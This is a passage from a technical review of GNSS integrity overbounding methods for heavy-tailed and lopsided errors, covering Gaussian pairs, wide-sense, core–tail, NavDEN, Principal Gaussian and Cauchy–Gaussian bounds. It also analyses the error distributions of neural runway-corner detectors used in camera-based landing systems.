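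The two-step method doesn't always give a tighter bound than a direct Gaussian pair. The Cauchy-Gaussian study used 4,562 errors, with a mean of only −0.019 m, from an hour of satellite measurements in urban Hong Kong. The two-step method gave b = 4.50 m and σ = 3.54 m, while a direct pair gave 5.00 m and 1.71 m. For a single error at K = 5.33, the limits b + Kσ are 23.4 m and 14.1 m, respectively. However, the researchers required the direct pair to enclose the data only over the observed range, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

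### The wide-sense overbound

Maliet and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2025, the wide-sense CDF overbound, which keeps DeCleene's inequalities but drops the requirements of symmetry and a single peak. If the error has a bias, the Gaussian centred on +b must cover the real tail to the right of +b, and the one centred on −b must cover the real tail to the left of −b. Such a bound exists for any b at least as large as the absolute value of the error's median, provided the tails are no heavier than Gaussian.

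Sums of lopsided errors can break DeCleene's bound, so the method adds a correction. If an error has b = 0 and satisfies the inequalities for some σ, the worst case on the right is an error that is zero half the time and otherwise follows the positive half of the Gaussian. This distribution is a right bound and its mirror image is a left bound, so the paired theorem applies to any sum of such errors.

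The sum of n such right bounds has a positive mean, which makes large totals more likely than a zero-mean Gaussian predicts. Maliet and colleagues calculated how much larger the limit has to be. They considered each possible number of non-zero terms separately and used a known theorem to show that equal weights give the largest totals in each case. The resulting factor A covers every satellite geometry, and their theorem states that

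PL = Σ|sᵢ|bᵢ + A · K · √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²)

is exceeded with no more than the permitted probability. They published values of A, including these:

| K | 5 errors | 10 errors | 20 errors | 40 errors | 100 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.53 |

For values between those listed, they recommend using the next larger number of errors and the next smaller K. With five errors at K = 5.33, this raises σ by 8%. With 100 errors it raises σ by 84%, although the true factor may be lower because the calculation is conservative.

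Errors known to be symmetric and single-peaked together count as one error, because DeCleene's theorem covers their sum. If only four of 100 errors have an unknown shape, the designer can use the factor for five errors (1.08) instead of the factor for 100 (1.84).

The method is also easy to check, because anyone with the error distribution can compare it with the broadcast b and σ. To check a two-step bound, an outsider would also need to find a suitable intermediate distribution. However, the factor A is valid only for a stated risk and number of errors, which the designer must know or limit in advance.

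Maliet and colleagues compared three methods on five days of measurements from a station in Toulouse. They divided each error by the standard deviation that aviation standards assign to it, so the figures below have no units. The median error was −0.23 for GPS and −0.16 for Galileo, Europe's satellite system.

| Method | GPS b | GPS σ | Galileo b | Galileo σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian pair, ε = 0.0025 | 4.90 | 3.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
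| Two-step, ε = 0.0025 | 1.60 | 5.63 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Wide-sense, before multiplying by A | 0.23 | 4.83 | 0.16 | 2.06 |

For GPS, the two-step search found no solution until b reached 1.60, seven times the median. Despite these differences, the protection levels were very close, with the wide-sense method slightly lower. A smaller bias came with a larger σ, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the formula γb + Kσ. With γ = 3, K = 5.33 and the factor A for 20 errors, the formula gives GPS values of 35 for both the pair and the two-step method, and 33 for the wide-sense method.

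The methods differ more on the lopsided error, as the last column of the table below shows. The true limits at a risk of one in ten million are about 10.4 m for the sum of four such errors and 71 m for the sum of 100. All the methods still require independent errors, except that a bias can cover shared signs. Blanch and colleagues and Maliet and colleagues both treat the collected sample as the true distribution, so their bounds don't allow for large errors missing from the sample.

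| Method | Shape each error must have | What the receiver needs | Main cost | Limit for 4 and 100 lopsided errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeCleene's overbound | Symmetric about zero, one peak | σ | No guarantee for sums of other errors | 10.7 m and 53 m (the second is unsafe) |
| Gaussian pair | Both tails close to the same Gaussian | b, σ | Biases add in full | No pair exists |
| Gaussian pair with excess mass, ε = 0.0025 | Any, with tails no heavier than Gaussian | b, σ, ε | Biases add in full, and K rises with the number of errors | 20.4 m and 297 m |
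| Two-step, ε = 0.0025 | Any, with tails no heavier than Gaussian | b, σ, ε | Biases add in full, and the bound is hard to compute and check | 15.5 m and 175 m |
| Wide-sense | Any, with tails no heavier than Gaussian | b, σ, A | σ grows with the number of errors, and any biases add in full | 11.5 m and 98 m |

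## What happens when large errors are more common than a Gaussian allows?

Every Gaussian bound described so far requires the error distribution to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A bias, a correction factor or some excess mass can compensate for a non-Gaussian shape in the middle of the distribution, but not for large errors that remain too common arbitrarily far into the tails.

### Why no Gaussian is wide enough

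Let T(x) be the probability that an error is greater than x. Suppose that T falls more slowly than exp(−cx²) for every positive c, meaning that T(x) exceeds exp(−cx²) at arbitrarily large x. Then no Gaussian overbounds the error on the whole line, whatever its mean or standard deviation.

To prove this, suppose that a Gaussian with mean b ≥ 0 and standard deviation σ did cover the right tail. A Gaussian variable is more than z standard deviations above its mean with a probability of at most ½exp(−z²/2). Beyond x = 2b, the distance from x to the mean is at least x/2, so the Gaussian's tail probability is at most

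½ · exp(−x²/8σ²).

Let c = 1/(8σ²). By assumption, T(x) is greater than exp(−x²/8σ²) at some point beyond 2b, so the Gaussian fails to cover the error there. A larger σ or a shifted mean only moves the failure further out. Excess mass doesn't help either, because it multiplies the Gaussian's tail by a constant, and a slightly smaller c offsets any constant.

The result applies to any tail that falls like a power of x, and to an exponential tail, exp(−x), which is above exp(−cx²) once x exceeds 1/c. It does not apply to a mixture of a few Gaussians centred on zero, because the widest of them overbounds the whole mixture. Navigation papers often call these mixtures heavy-tailed too, and some of the bounds they propose for "heavy-tailed errors" work only for such mixtures.

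### Covering the error down to a chosen probability

A Gaussian can still cover a symmetric, single-peaked error out to any chosen point. As with Shively's sample, the σ needed is the largest x/z up to that point. Here z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian exceeds with probability T(x).

For example, a Student-t error with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 m has a density much like a Gaussian's near the center and a standard deviation of only 1.29 m, but far from the center its tail probability falls as 1/x⁵. The ratio x/z keeps rising with distance, so the largest error in the covered range determines σ.

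| One-sided probability where cover ends | Student-t error at that probability | Gaussian standard deviations at that probability | σ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 5.9 m | 3.09 | 1.9 m |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15.5 m | 4.26 | 3.6 m |
| 10⁻⁷ | 39.3 m | 5.20 | 7.6 m |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.9 m | 6.00 | 16.5 m |

When the uncovered probability falls by a factor of 100, the error distance grows by a factor of about 2.5, but the Gaussian multiplier grows much less. The σ in the last column therefore roughly doubles each time, with no upper limit. If the error had a hard physical limit, a Gaussian could cover it, but σ would still have to be large. With a limit of 100 m, for example, σ would need to be about 15.4 m to cover all of this error.

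When errors are summed, the uncovered part of each distribution must also be accounted for. Trilles and colleagues describe core–tail overbounding, which Rife, Pullen and Pervan introduced in 2004. It divides each overbound into an explicit core, usually Gaussian, and a tail of total probability Pₜ about which the designer assumes nothing. The calculation uses the worst case, placing half of the tail's probability at minus infinity and half at plus infinity, so any sum that includes a tail error counts as infinitely large. For n errors, the uncovered probability is at most nPₜ, and the cores add up as before.

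Call the uncovered probability of the sum P and the permitted risk R. The multiplier K then has to satisfy

P + (1 − P) · 2[1 − Φ(K)] = R.

This has a solution only if P is less than R. Otherwise the protection level is infinite, because the unknown tail alone could use up the whole budget.

Suppose a position error is the sum of four of the Student-t errors above and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷. If the designer allocates half of that risk to the uncovered tails, each error may have an uncovered probability of 1.25×10⁻⁸, or 6.25×10⁻⁹ on each side. A Gaussian core that covers the rest of each error needs a σ of 12.0 m. The other half of the risk gives K = 5.45, so the protection level is 5.45 × 12.0 × √4 = 131 m. This is more than double the true limit at this risk, which is about 60 m. Both distances exceed the 50 m vertical alert limit for LPV.

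The designer needs to know only that the probability of the uncovered tail is small enough, not what shape the tail has. But no one has seen the errors in that tail. Showing from data alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.25×10⁻⁸ of the errors fall outside the covered range would require about 240 million independent errors, all within that range. At Shively's estimate of 25,000 independent errors a year, collecting them would take 9,600 years. Trilles and colleagues say that this is why designers rarely use the core–tail method, and that they often simply assume the Gaussian bound holds to infinity.

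Maliet and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which the designer checks the inequalities only out to a quantile somewhat beyond the permitted risk R. Core–tail overbounding can justify this, but when n errors are summed, the check for each error must extend to tail probabilities well below R/n, not just below R.

### How satellite programmes chose their tails

For ground-based augmentation, the usual approach was to inflate σ and make a separate argument about the tail. Shively compared five ways of doing this for LAAS. Each multiplies the sample standard deviation by a factor meant to give 90% confidence in the bound. They differ mainly in what the designer assumes about errors beyond the data.

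| What the designer assumes | How the data set the factor | Resulting factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole distribution is Gaussian | Only the sampling error of the standard deviation counts | About 1.1 for 100 samples, under 1.02 for more than 2,000 |
| The tail is Gaussian beyond 2.9σ | Count the errors beyond 2.9σ and allow for chance | Slightly larger |
| The tail is Gaussian beyond the largest observed error | Find the Gaussian that fits having seen nothing further out | Larger again for big samples, and nearly constant |
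| The errors are a mixture of Gaussians | Estimate the widest component from the second and fourth moments | At least 1.34 when the components have σ of 0.5 and 1.5 |
| The tail is exponential | Test the density and the tail probability at a chosen point | Largest of the five |

The third method shows that an absence of large errors proves little. The largest error in 10,000 samples is typically about 4σ. If none is larger, we can say with 90% confidence only that the probability of a larger error is below 2.3 in 10,000. A Gaussian has that probability beyond 3.7σ, so the factor is 4.0/3.7, or almost 1.1. This calculation gives no protection if the tail is not Gaussian beyond 4σ.

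The exponential method makes the most cautious assumption. Suppose one receiver's error matches a Gaussian up to 1.96σ and then continues as an exponential with the same density and tail probability at that point. The LAAS bound is based on a one-sided tail probability of about 3×10⁻⁹, which a Gaussian reaches at 5.81σ but this error reaches only at 8.8σ. The bound's σ would therefore have to be inflated by a factor of 1.5 even if the core were known perfectly. Shively then allowed for averaging over three ground receivers, which thins the tail, and for the limited sample, which raises the factor again.

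Inflating the Gaussian this way makes it match the exponential tail at one distance, 8.8σ. Beyond that the exponential is heavier, as the impossibility result implies. The part of the tail that the Gaussian doesn't cover has a total probability of about 6×10⁻⁹, which is already the entire risk that LAAS allows for this bound. The core–tail theorem therefore gives no finite protection level for a sum of such errors, and the designer needs a separate argument about how exponential tails combine.

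Shively recommended the Gaussian mixture as the most plausible assumption and could not cite a data set that supported the simplest one. Every observed distribution needed considerably more inflation than a purely Gaussian model predicts.

Collecting more data reveals the tail of an error distribution only slowly. Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2023), in *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding*, examined satellite errors measured between two permanent reference stations near Minneapolis. For satellites between 30° and 35° above the horizon, the largest error was 7.12 m in one month of data and 8.64 m in a full year. Twelve times as much data extended the visible tail by 21%.

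Advanced RAIM handles the unseen part of the tail differently. The receiver compares redundant satellites with one another, using an error model from an integrity support message. Maliet and colleagues explain that the message contains a bias and a σ for a pair of Gaussians that bound the clock and orbit errors. It also gives the probability that a satellite is faulty. The Gaussian pair has to hold only for errors outside that fault allowance, so its providers declare it valid only down to a stated probability. Rarer and larger errors count as faults, which the receiver's consistency checks have to catch. This approach still requires evidence about the tail, namely how often faults occur and how reliably the checks find them.

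### Bounds whose tails fall more slowly

DeCleene's theorem allows any symmetric, single-peaked distribution, including non-Gaussian ones with heavy tails. If the designer knew that the errors in the earlier example followed the Student-t distribution, the designer could use that distribution as its own overbound, and the protection level for four errors would fall from 131 m to 60 m.

Using a non-Gaussian overbound makes the protection level harder to calculate. A sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the receiver needs only a square root, but most other distributions have no such formula and must be convolved numerically. Yan and colleagues first replace each smooth distribution with a stepped one that rounds every error outward, so that it is still an overbound, and then convolve the results with a fast Fourier transform. Calculating one protection level from fifteen measurements took 0.08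 seconds on a laptop.

The designer also has to choose a tail that is heavy enough but no heavier than necessary. Larson, Gebre-Egziabher and Rife (2019), in *Gaussian-Pareto overbounding of DGNSS pseudoranges from CORS*, based the choice on extreme value theory. For almost any continuous distribution, the errors beyond a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Their bound is Gaussian in the centre, and beyond u it has the tail

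P(error > x) = T(u) · [1 + γ(x − u)/β]^(−1/γ).

The parameter β sets the tail's scale, and γ sets its heaviness. A γ of 0 gives an exponential tail, like the one in Shively's last method, and a positive γ gives a power-law tail. For the Student-t error, γ is 0.2.

The theory justifies the form of the tail, but the designer still has to estimate γ from the data. Suppose errors exceed the threshold with probability 10⁻³, and the designer needs the error that is exceeded with probability 5×10⁻⁸, which is 20,000 times rarer. That error lies 17β beyond the threshold if γ = 0.1, 31β if γ = 0.2, and 62β if γ = 0.3. Misestimating γ by 0.1 therefore changes the distance by about a factor of two.

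Larson and colleagues applied the Gaussian–Pareto bound to differential errors, which remain after a receiver corrects its measurements with those of a nearby station. When Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on the Minneapolis data, this bound followed the tails more closely than the other bounds they tested. But there is no proof that the bound still holds after convolution. The designer fits the left and right tails separately, so the bound need not be symmetric, and its density need not fall steadily where the pieces join. Yan and colleagues therefore did not compute a protection level for it.

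The half-distributions used in the wide-sense method suggest a way around this problem. If the Gaussian–Pareto curve covers the right tail, then setting its negative errors to zero and leaving the rest unchanged gives a valid right bound. The paired theorem applies to sums of such errors, whatever the shape of their distributions. The resulting protection level would be safe if the tail model were right, but would become more conservative as the number of errors grew.

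*Multivariate error overbounding with a Gaussian-pareto model* (2019) extends the idea to errors with several components. It bounds the length of the error vector, again with a Gaussian shape near zero and a Pareto tail, and fits the bound separately in different directions. Trilles and colleagues note that this problem still has no general theory, because the length of a vector is not a weighted sum of its components.

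The navigation discrete envelope, or NavDEN, which Rife and Pervan proposed in 2012, solves the convolution problem from the start. It is a pair of staircases that enclose the real CDF, so the paired theorem protects it for errors of any shape. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* gives the formulas. In the centre, the left staircase follows a Gaussian shifted to the left by a fixed number of steps. In the outer left tail, the Gaussian quantile that belongs to each step still changes by equal amounts, but the position of step k is, apart from rounding,

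C · ln[1 − (k + kₜ)/(kₘ + kₜ)] − kₜ − k_b.

Here kₜ marks the edge of the centre, k_b is the shift, kₘ (a negative number) is the last step and C sets the curvature. The steps are fairly even close to the centre but spread apart faster and faster further out, and the logarithm is minus infinity at k = kₘ. The bound therefore puts a very small probability at an infinite distance, as core–tail overbounding does, and can follow a heavy tail as far as the bound's last finite step.

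The steps of the same staircase get closer together on the right-hand side, which makes that tail lighter than a Gaussian's, so NavDEN avoids the large bias that a Gaussian pair needs. The Cauchy–Gaussian study fitted NavDEN to the hour of Hong Kong measurements for which the two-step method needed a bias of 4.50 m. NavDEN needed a shift of 0.8 m (four steps of 0.2 m). At a risk of 10⁻⁹, its protection levels were on average about a third lower than the two-step method's.

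### Bounds that fit the centre more closely

A non-Gaussian bound can also reduce the protection level when a Gaussian is able to bound the errors. Suppose 90% of errors come from a Gaussian with σ = 0.5 m and 10% from one with σ = 1.5 m. A single Gaussian with σ = 1.5 m overbounds this mixture, and for a sum of four errors it gives a protection level of 16.0 m at a risk of 10⁻⁷. The mixture itself gives only about 11.3 m. The single-Gaussian level is too high because it is calculated as if all four errors always came from the wide component, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

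The Principal Gaussian overbound of Yan and colleagues recovers part of this difference. Its construction begins with a fitted mixture of two Gaussians, both centred on zero. Let p be the share of the narrow component, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the densities of the narrow and wide components. The overbound's density is

p·φ₁(x) + c for |x| ≤ x₀, and

(1 + k)(1 − p)·φ₂(x) for |x| > x₀.

In the tail, the bound drops the narrow component and multiplies the wide one by 1 + k to compensate. In the centre, it keeps the narrow component and replaces the wide one with a constant density c. The boundary x₀ is where an error is equally likely to have come from either component, or closer in if the centre would otherwise still look too heavy-tailed. For the mixture above, x₀ is 1.08 m, k is 0.59 and c is 0.0245 per metre. Beyond x₀, the bound has only 16% of the probability that a full Gaussian with σ =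 1.5 m would have.

The density decreases away from zero on both sides, with a downward jump at x₀, so DeCleene's theorem applies if the real errors are also symmetric with a single peak. A fitted mixture may not cover every observed error, so a last step widens its two components until the bound covers the whole sample.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on the Minneapolis data from 2020 and on 57 minutes of measurements from a partly built-up stretch of Hong Kong's coast. The method had no clear advantage for satellites 60° to 65° above the Minneapolis horizon, where the tails were close to Gaussian, and they recommend an ordinary Gaussian there. In Hong Kong, it reduced the average protection level at a risk of 10⁻⁹ by 78.6% compared with the two-step method, and no position error exceeded the reduced level.

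That reduction partly reflects a weaker guarantee, because the Principal Gaussian bound relies on symmetry, which the two-step method does not require. Yan and colleagues report that the left tail of the Hong Kong errors was much heavier than the right. The bound covers both tails of the sample, but DeCleene's theorem does not guarantee that it also holds for sums of such lopsided errors. The test ran for less than an hour with one position fix per second, so the absence of failures provides almost no evidence about a risk of 10⁻⁹. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) has since used the Principal Gaussian bound, alongside an ordinary Gaussian one, to model nominal errors when looking for faulty measurements.

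The Cauchy–Gaussian overbound, from January 2026, uses a different curve for the centre. The Cauchy distribution with scale λ has the CDF

F(x) = ½ + (1/π)·arctan(x/λ).

The Cauchy curve has a sharp peak and extremely heavy tails. It would be useless as a bound by itself, because with λ = 0.83 m the limit for a single error at a risk of 10⁻⁷ would be about 5,300 km. The method therefore uses the Cauchy curve only near the centre and a Gaussian further out.

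For symmetric errors, the designer first finds the narrowest Cauchy distribution and the narrowest Gaussian that each overbound the data. Switching from one to the other where they cross would make the density jump upward, creating a second peak, so DeCleene's theorem would no longer apply. The designer instead connects the two CDFs with a straight line that touches both, which keeps the density constant between them. The line is still an overbound. For positive errors, the CDF of a single-peaked error curves downward, so if it is not below either end of the line, it is not below the line anywhere in between.

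The researchers tried this on simulated errors, 90% with σ = 1 m and 10% with σ = 10 m. The Cauchy part had λ = 0.83 m, the Gaussian part had σ = 8.72 m, and the straight section ran from 12.76 m to 22.55 m. Over 24 simulated hours, the protection level at a risk of 10⁻⁹ was on average 15% lower than with a single Gaussian of the same σ. The reduction ranged from 7% to 26%, depending on satellite geometry.

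With these parameters, a bound can also fit the visible data and still fail at larger errors. To bound this mixture at every error size, a Gaussian tail needs a σ of at least 10 m. With a σ of 8.72 m, the mixture's tail is heavier than the bound's beyond about 37 m, where the tail probability is around 10⁻⁵. For a single error, the limit at a risk of 10⁻⁹ would be 53 m, and the real error would exceed it ten times as often as permitted. The simulation could not have shown this because it covered only 864 moments and its largest vertical error was 12.15 m.

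For lopsided errors, the method builds a pair of bounds, one left and one right. To build the right bound, the designer first joins a Gaussian to the left of a small bias m with a Cauchy distribution to the right of it, choosing the scales so that the two halves meet smoothly. The designer also fits an ordinary Gaussian pair, then takes the higher of the two right-hand CDFs at every point. Both lie below the real CDF, so the higher one does too, and it is a tighter bound. The left bound is built in the mirror-image way. The paired theorem then covers sums of errors without any condition on shape.

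On the Hong Kong data from the earlier comparison, the Cauchy part needed a bias of only 0.05 m. The average protection level was 21% lower than NavDEN's and 47.7% lower than the two-step method's. The advantage was greatest when a few errors were much larger than the rest. In simulations, as the share of errors with σ = 10 m fell from 40% to 5%, the reduction against the two-step method rose from 6.5% to 24%. However, as with the Gaussian pair in that study, the bound had to enclose only the observed range of 4,562 errors, which provides little evidence about probabilities below about one in a thousand.

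| Bound | Far tail | Errors for which sums are safe | Average protection level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian–Pareto | Exponential or power law | No proof | Not computed |
| NavDEN | Flares outward to its last finite step | Any shape | About a third below two-step (Hong Kong) |
| Principal Gaussian | Gaussian | Symmetric about zero, one peak | 79% below two-step (Hong Kong coast) |
| Cauchy–Gaussian, symmetric | Gaussian | Symmetric about zero, one peak | 15% below a single Gaussian (simulated) |
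| Cauchy–Gaussian, paired | Gaussian | Any shape | 21% below NavDEN and 48% below two-step (Hong Kong) |

The third column assumes that the bound covers the whole error distribution, including the tail beyond the data. The percentages come from different data and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The second column matters more for an error like the Student-t. The two newest bounds end in Gaussian tails, so the impossibility result applies to them as it does to a single Gaussian, and they can cover such an error only down to a chosen probability. The Gaussian–Pareto bound can cover it completely if γ is at least 0.2, but γ has to be estimated from the same limited sample.

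## What do the errors of neural runway detectors look like?

Each bound described so far suits only certain shapes of error distribution. To choose one for a camera, a designer needs to know the distribution of a network's errors in locating runway corners. Three recent studies measured these errors on runway images and describe the common ones fairly well, but they contain little data on rare, large errors. Much of the argument that the distributions have heavy tails and multiple peaks is therefore based on how the networks work and on tests with photographs of people.

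### Everyday errors on runway images

Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images from the viewpoint of a landing aircraft, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped each image to a 224-pixel square containing the whole runway, first shrinking the image if the runway was too large to fit. For each runway corner, their network produces a coarse grid of scores, converts them into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average position. A separate output gives σ for each coordinate. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for an error r is r²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant. The first term penalises a σ too small for the error, and the second penalises a needlessly large one.

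The researchers tried this design on three standard image networks. The mean errors were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 when the same networks had a conventional output stage. For the first network, they plotted a calibration curve, which compares the predicted frequency of errors up to each size with the observed frequency. The curve was close to the diagonal, but the network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest raising every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. The typical σ was about 1 pixel. A Gaussian with that σ has a mean absolute error of 0.80 pixels, which matches the first network's measured error.

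The Airbus study by Klushyn and colleagues used far more data, with over a million real images from cameras on landing aircraft. The images covered the approach from about 6 km before the runway to touchdown, by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. Differential GPS provided the true aircraft positions. After adding the uncertainty output to their trained detector, the researchers used a held-out 5% of the images to rescale its predicted spreads and another 10% for testing. The resulting Gaussians closely matched the observed errors. Calibration was poorer for the aircraft positions computed from them, and the predicted spreads did not reliably indicate failures in fog.

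Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) used a harder test in a third study, *Keyline Detection with YOLO*. They trained a detector on real images from 95 airports and tested it on 683 images from 38 approaches to ten other airports. They avoided LARD because it contains no partly visible runways. In their own training images, about 15% of the runway corners were out of view, usually because the aircraft was so close that the near end had left the frame.

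At least three corners were visible in 77.7% of the test images, but the corner detector located three to within about 4% of the runway's apparent size in only 71.3%. That tolerance is 6 pixels for a runway that fills a box of 200 by 100 pixels. In about one in twelve of the images with enough visible corners, the detector either misplaced a corner by more than this or did not report it with enough confidence. Only a misplaced corner counts as an error for an overbound, and the figures do not separate the two kinds of failure. They do suggest that sub-pixel average errors on cropped images overstate performance at unfamiliar airports.

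### Why training can leave large errors uncorrected

The two Airbus detectors belong to the YOLO family, which finds objects and their keypoints in a single pass. Such detectors usually learn by maximising object keypoint similarity (OKS). For one corner with an error of r pixels, the loss is

1 − exp(−r²/2s²κ²),

where s is the square root of the object's area in the image and κ is a chosen tolerance. The loss is close to zero for a small error and levels off at 1 for a large one.

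What matters for training is the slope of the loss, which statisticians call the influence function. It determines how strongly one error changes the network. Apart from a constant factor, Klushyn and colleagues give it as

ψ(r) = r · exp(−r²/2s²κ²).

This influence is greatest at r = sκ and then falls rapidly towards zero. With a Gaussian loss of fixed width, it would keep growing in proportion to the error. The table compares these two losses with one based on a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Only changes within a column are meaningful.

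| Error, in multiples of sκ | Influence under a Gaussian loss | Under a Student-t loss | Under the OKS loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.17 | 0.00002 |

Fritsch and colleagues score runway corners with κ = 0.035, so for a runway in a box of 200 by 100 pixels, sκ is about 5 pixels. A corner that is 25 pixels off has over 30,000 times less influence on training than one that is 5 pixels off, so training does almost nothing to correct it.

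Designers accept this neglect of large errors because many large errors in training data come from wrong labels or hidden keypoints, and trying to reduce them would make the other predictions worse. Fritsch and colleagues note that, for keypoints, the OKS loss gives more stable training and better final accuracy than a loss proportional to the error. However, the neglected errors matter most for an integrity bound.

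The argument makes heavy tails plausible but does not prove them. A network can learn from easier cases how to get difficult ones right, and the loss alone does not determine how often gross errors occur. The argument also does not apply to the network of Valentin and colleagues, because its Gaussian loss keeps penalising large errors. That network can, however, reduce the penalty by predicting a larger σ.

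Klushyn and colleagues tested the idea on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which the keypoints are people's joints and facial features. They fitted a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution to the errors of four detectors on 20% of the validation images, then tested the fits on the rest. For confidence levels from 1% to 99%, they compared the share of errors that should fall inside each predicted region with the share that did. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

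| Detector | Gaussian | Student-t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO-NAS-Pose, small | 5.82 | 0.16 |
| YOLO-NAS-Pose, large | 6.02 | 0.20 |
| YOLO26-Pose, small | 5.54 | 0.55 |
| YOLO26-Pose, large | 6.58 | 0.37 |

The Student-t distribution fitted much better in every case. For the large YOLO-NAS-Pose detector, rescaling the Gaussian made the predicted variance more accurate but increased the gap from 2.52 to 6.02 points. A few large errors account for much of the variance, so a Gaussian that matches the variance is too wide for ordinary errors and still too narrow for the largest ones.

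One detector was also retrained with a modified loss intended to make its errors more Gaussian. This improved the fit in the middle of the distribution, but extreme errors remained too common. The modified loss still gives large errors little weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fully Gaussian loss would have removed them.

The Gaussian fitted errors on the landing images much better than errors on COCO. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the simpler task, since runways have a fixed shape, vary less in appearance and are less often hidden. They fitted only a Gaussian to the runway errors because the navigation filter that uses the results requires one, so heavy tails in these errors are inferred from the loss function, not measured as they were for errors on people. The good Gaussian fit is evidence against heavy tails among common runway errors, but it doesn't show how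 errors are distributed beyond the 99% level.

### Errors with more than one peak

Large errors can have a different cause from small ones. If a detector mistakes one feature for another, the error is roughly the distance between them, and repeated mistakes of this kind produce a second peak in the error distribution.

In the COCO results, for example, the detectors often confused left and right legs, which put knees and ankles in the wrong place. This is only weak evidence that runway detectors would confuse left and right corners, because a person may face towards or away from the camera, whereas the left edge of a runway is always on the left for an aircraft on approach. None of the three runway studies reports how often corners are swapped.

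Other confusions are better documented on runways. Valentin and colleagues show an image in which their network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, which they describe as a common failure mode. Fritsch and colleagues show a general-purpose line detector, trained on the same runway images as their own detector, that missed the far edge of a runway and picked out a taxiway instead. These examples don't establish how often such mistakes happen.

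An error of 184 m in the position of a runway's far end can be hard to notice because the far end is strongly foreshortened. For an aircraft 150 m above the runway and 5 km from its far end, with a camera whose focal length is 2,600 pixels (a field of view of about 60° across a 3,000-pixel image), moving the far end 184 m closer shifts it in the image by only about 3 pixels. With a σ of 1 pixel, the mistake would appear in the data as a small bump, always on the same side of the main peak, and would usually affect both far corners.

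Confusing features that are farther apart would be more damaging. Suppose a corner's error normally has a σ of 1 pixel, but in one image in 10,000 the network marks the edge of a taxiway 60 pixels to the right. This adds only 0.006 pixels to the mean error, and 1,261 images would have an 88% chance of containing no such case. Yet a zero-mean Gaussian would need a σ of nearly 16 pixels to overbound the right-hand tail. Even then, DeCleene's theorem would not apply to sums of such errors.

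The network's design also affects where these errors fall, because Valentin and colleagues use a weighted average, which can give a position between two features. If the grid gives 95% of the weight to the true corner and 5% to a similar feature 40 pixels away, the reported position is 2 pixels off. With equal weights, it is 20 pixels off and matches neither feature. Ambiguous images could therefore produce errors between the peaks and a long tail on one side. This follows from the arithmetic of the average, but the study does not report errors in enough detail to show how often it happens.

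The largest jump would come from choosing the wrong runway. The images used by Fritsch and colleagues contain 1.49 runways on average and up to four. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing system in which the detector proposes several candidates and the software keeps the one with the highest confidence score. If two parallel runways have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the image could reverse their ranking, and all four corners would jump to the other runway together. This mechanism is plausible, but how often it occurs is unknown.

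The usual scoring method would not reveal this mistake. Klushyn and colleagues pair each detection with a labelled runway and measure the spread of errors only for pairs whose similarity, averaged over the four corners, is at least 0.5. If the detector finds both parallel runways, each is paired with its own label, and both count as correct whichever one the landing software later selects. A detection far from any labelled runway is excluded from the error statistics. A detection with one wildly wrong corner can still be included, because if the other three are perfect the average is 0.75. The reported distribution therefore describes how accurately the detector places corners once it has found the right runway.

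Similar mistakes occur in camera systems that use no neural network. Stereo visual odometry estimates a vehicle's motion by matching small image features between successive pairs of images. Navigation researchers needed a Gaussian much wider than one with the sample's standard deviation to overbound the errors in the matched points. The problem was worst in a neighbourhood scene, where roofs, roads and leaves had many similar-looking features. Moving objects and wrong depth estimates caused other large errors.

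Adding two checks made the required σ much smaller and nearly the same across ten kinds of scene. One check rejected a match if another feature looked almost as similar, and the other rejected points that appeared to move further between pictures than the camera plausibly could. The resulting σ also covered two scenes that were not used to choose it. But the Gaussian had to cover the errors only down to a probability of 10⁻⁵, and anything rarer counted as a fault. Stricter checks also left some pictures with too few matches to compute any motion. A stereo system can discard many matches because it starts with so many, whereas a runway detector has only four corners.

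### Does the central limit theorem make the errors Gaussian?

Valentin and colleagues justify their Gaussian model by arguing that keypoint errors come from several independent sources, including camera noise, the pixel grid, changes in lighting and the network's approximation error. The sum of such errors tends towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

This is a reasonable explanation for small errors around a correctly identified corner, and the calibration curve supports it. But the theorem requires many contributions, none of which dominates, and one of the four kinds in the argument, the network's approximation error, can outweigh the rest. When the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway edge, the error comes from picking the wrong feature, and adding a little camera noise does not make it Gaussian. The sources also may not be independent, because poor lighting can increase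 both the camera noise and the network's error.

Even when its conditions hold, the central limit theorem guarantees little about the far tail. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the difference between the CDF of a sum of n independent, identically distributed errors and the Gaussian CDF at about 0.47ρ/√n, where ρ depends on the shape of the error distribution and is at least 1. The sum would need more than 20 trillion errors for this general bound to be as small as 10⁻⁷. Some sums approach a Gaussian much faster, but one would have to show this for the errors in question.

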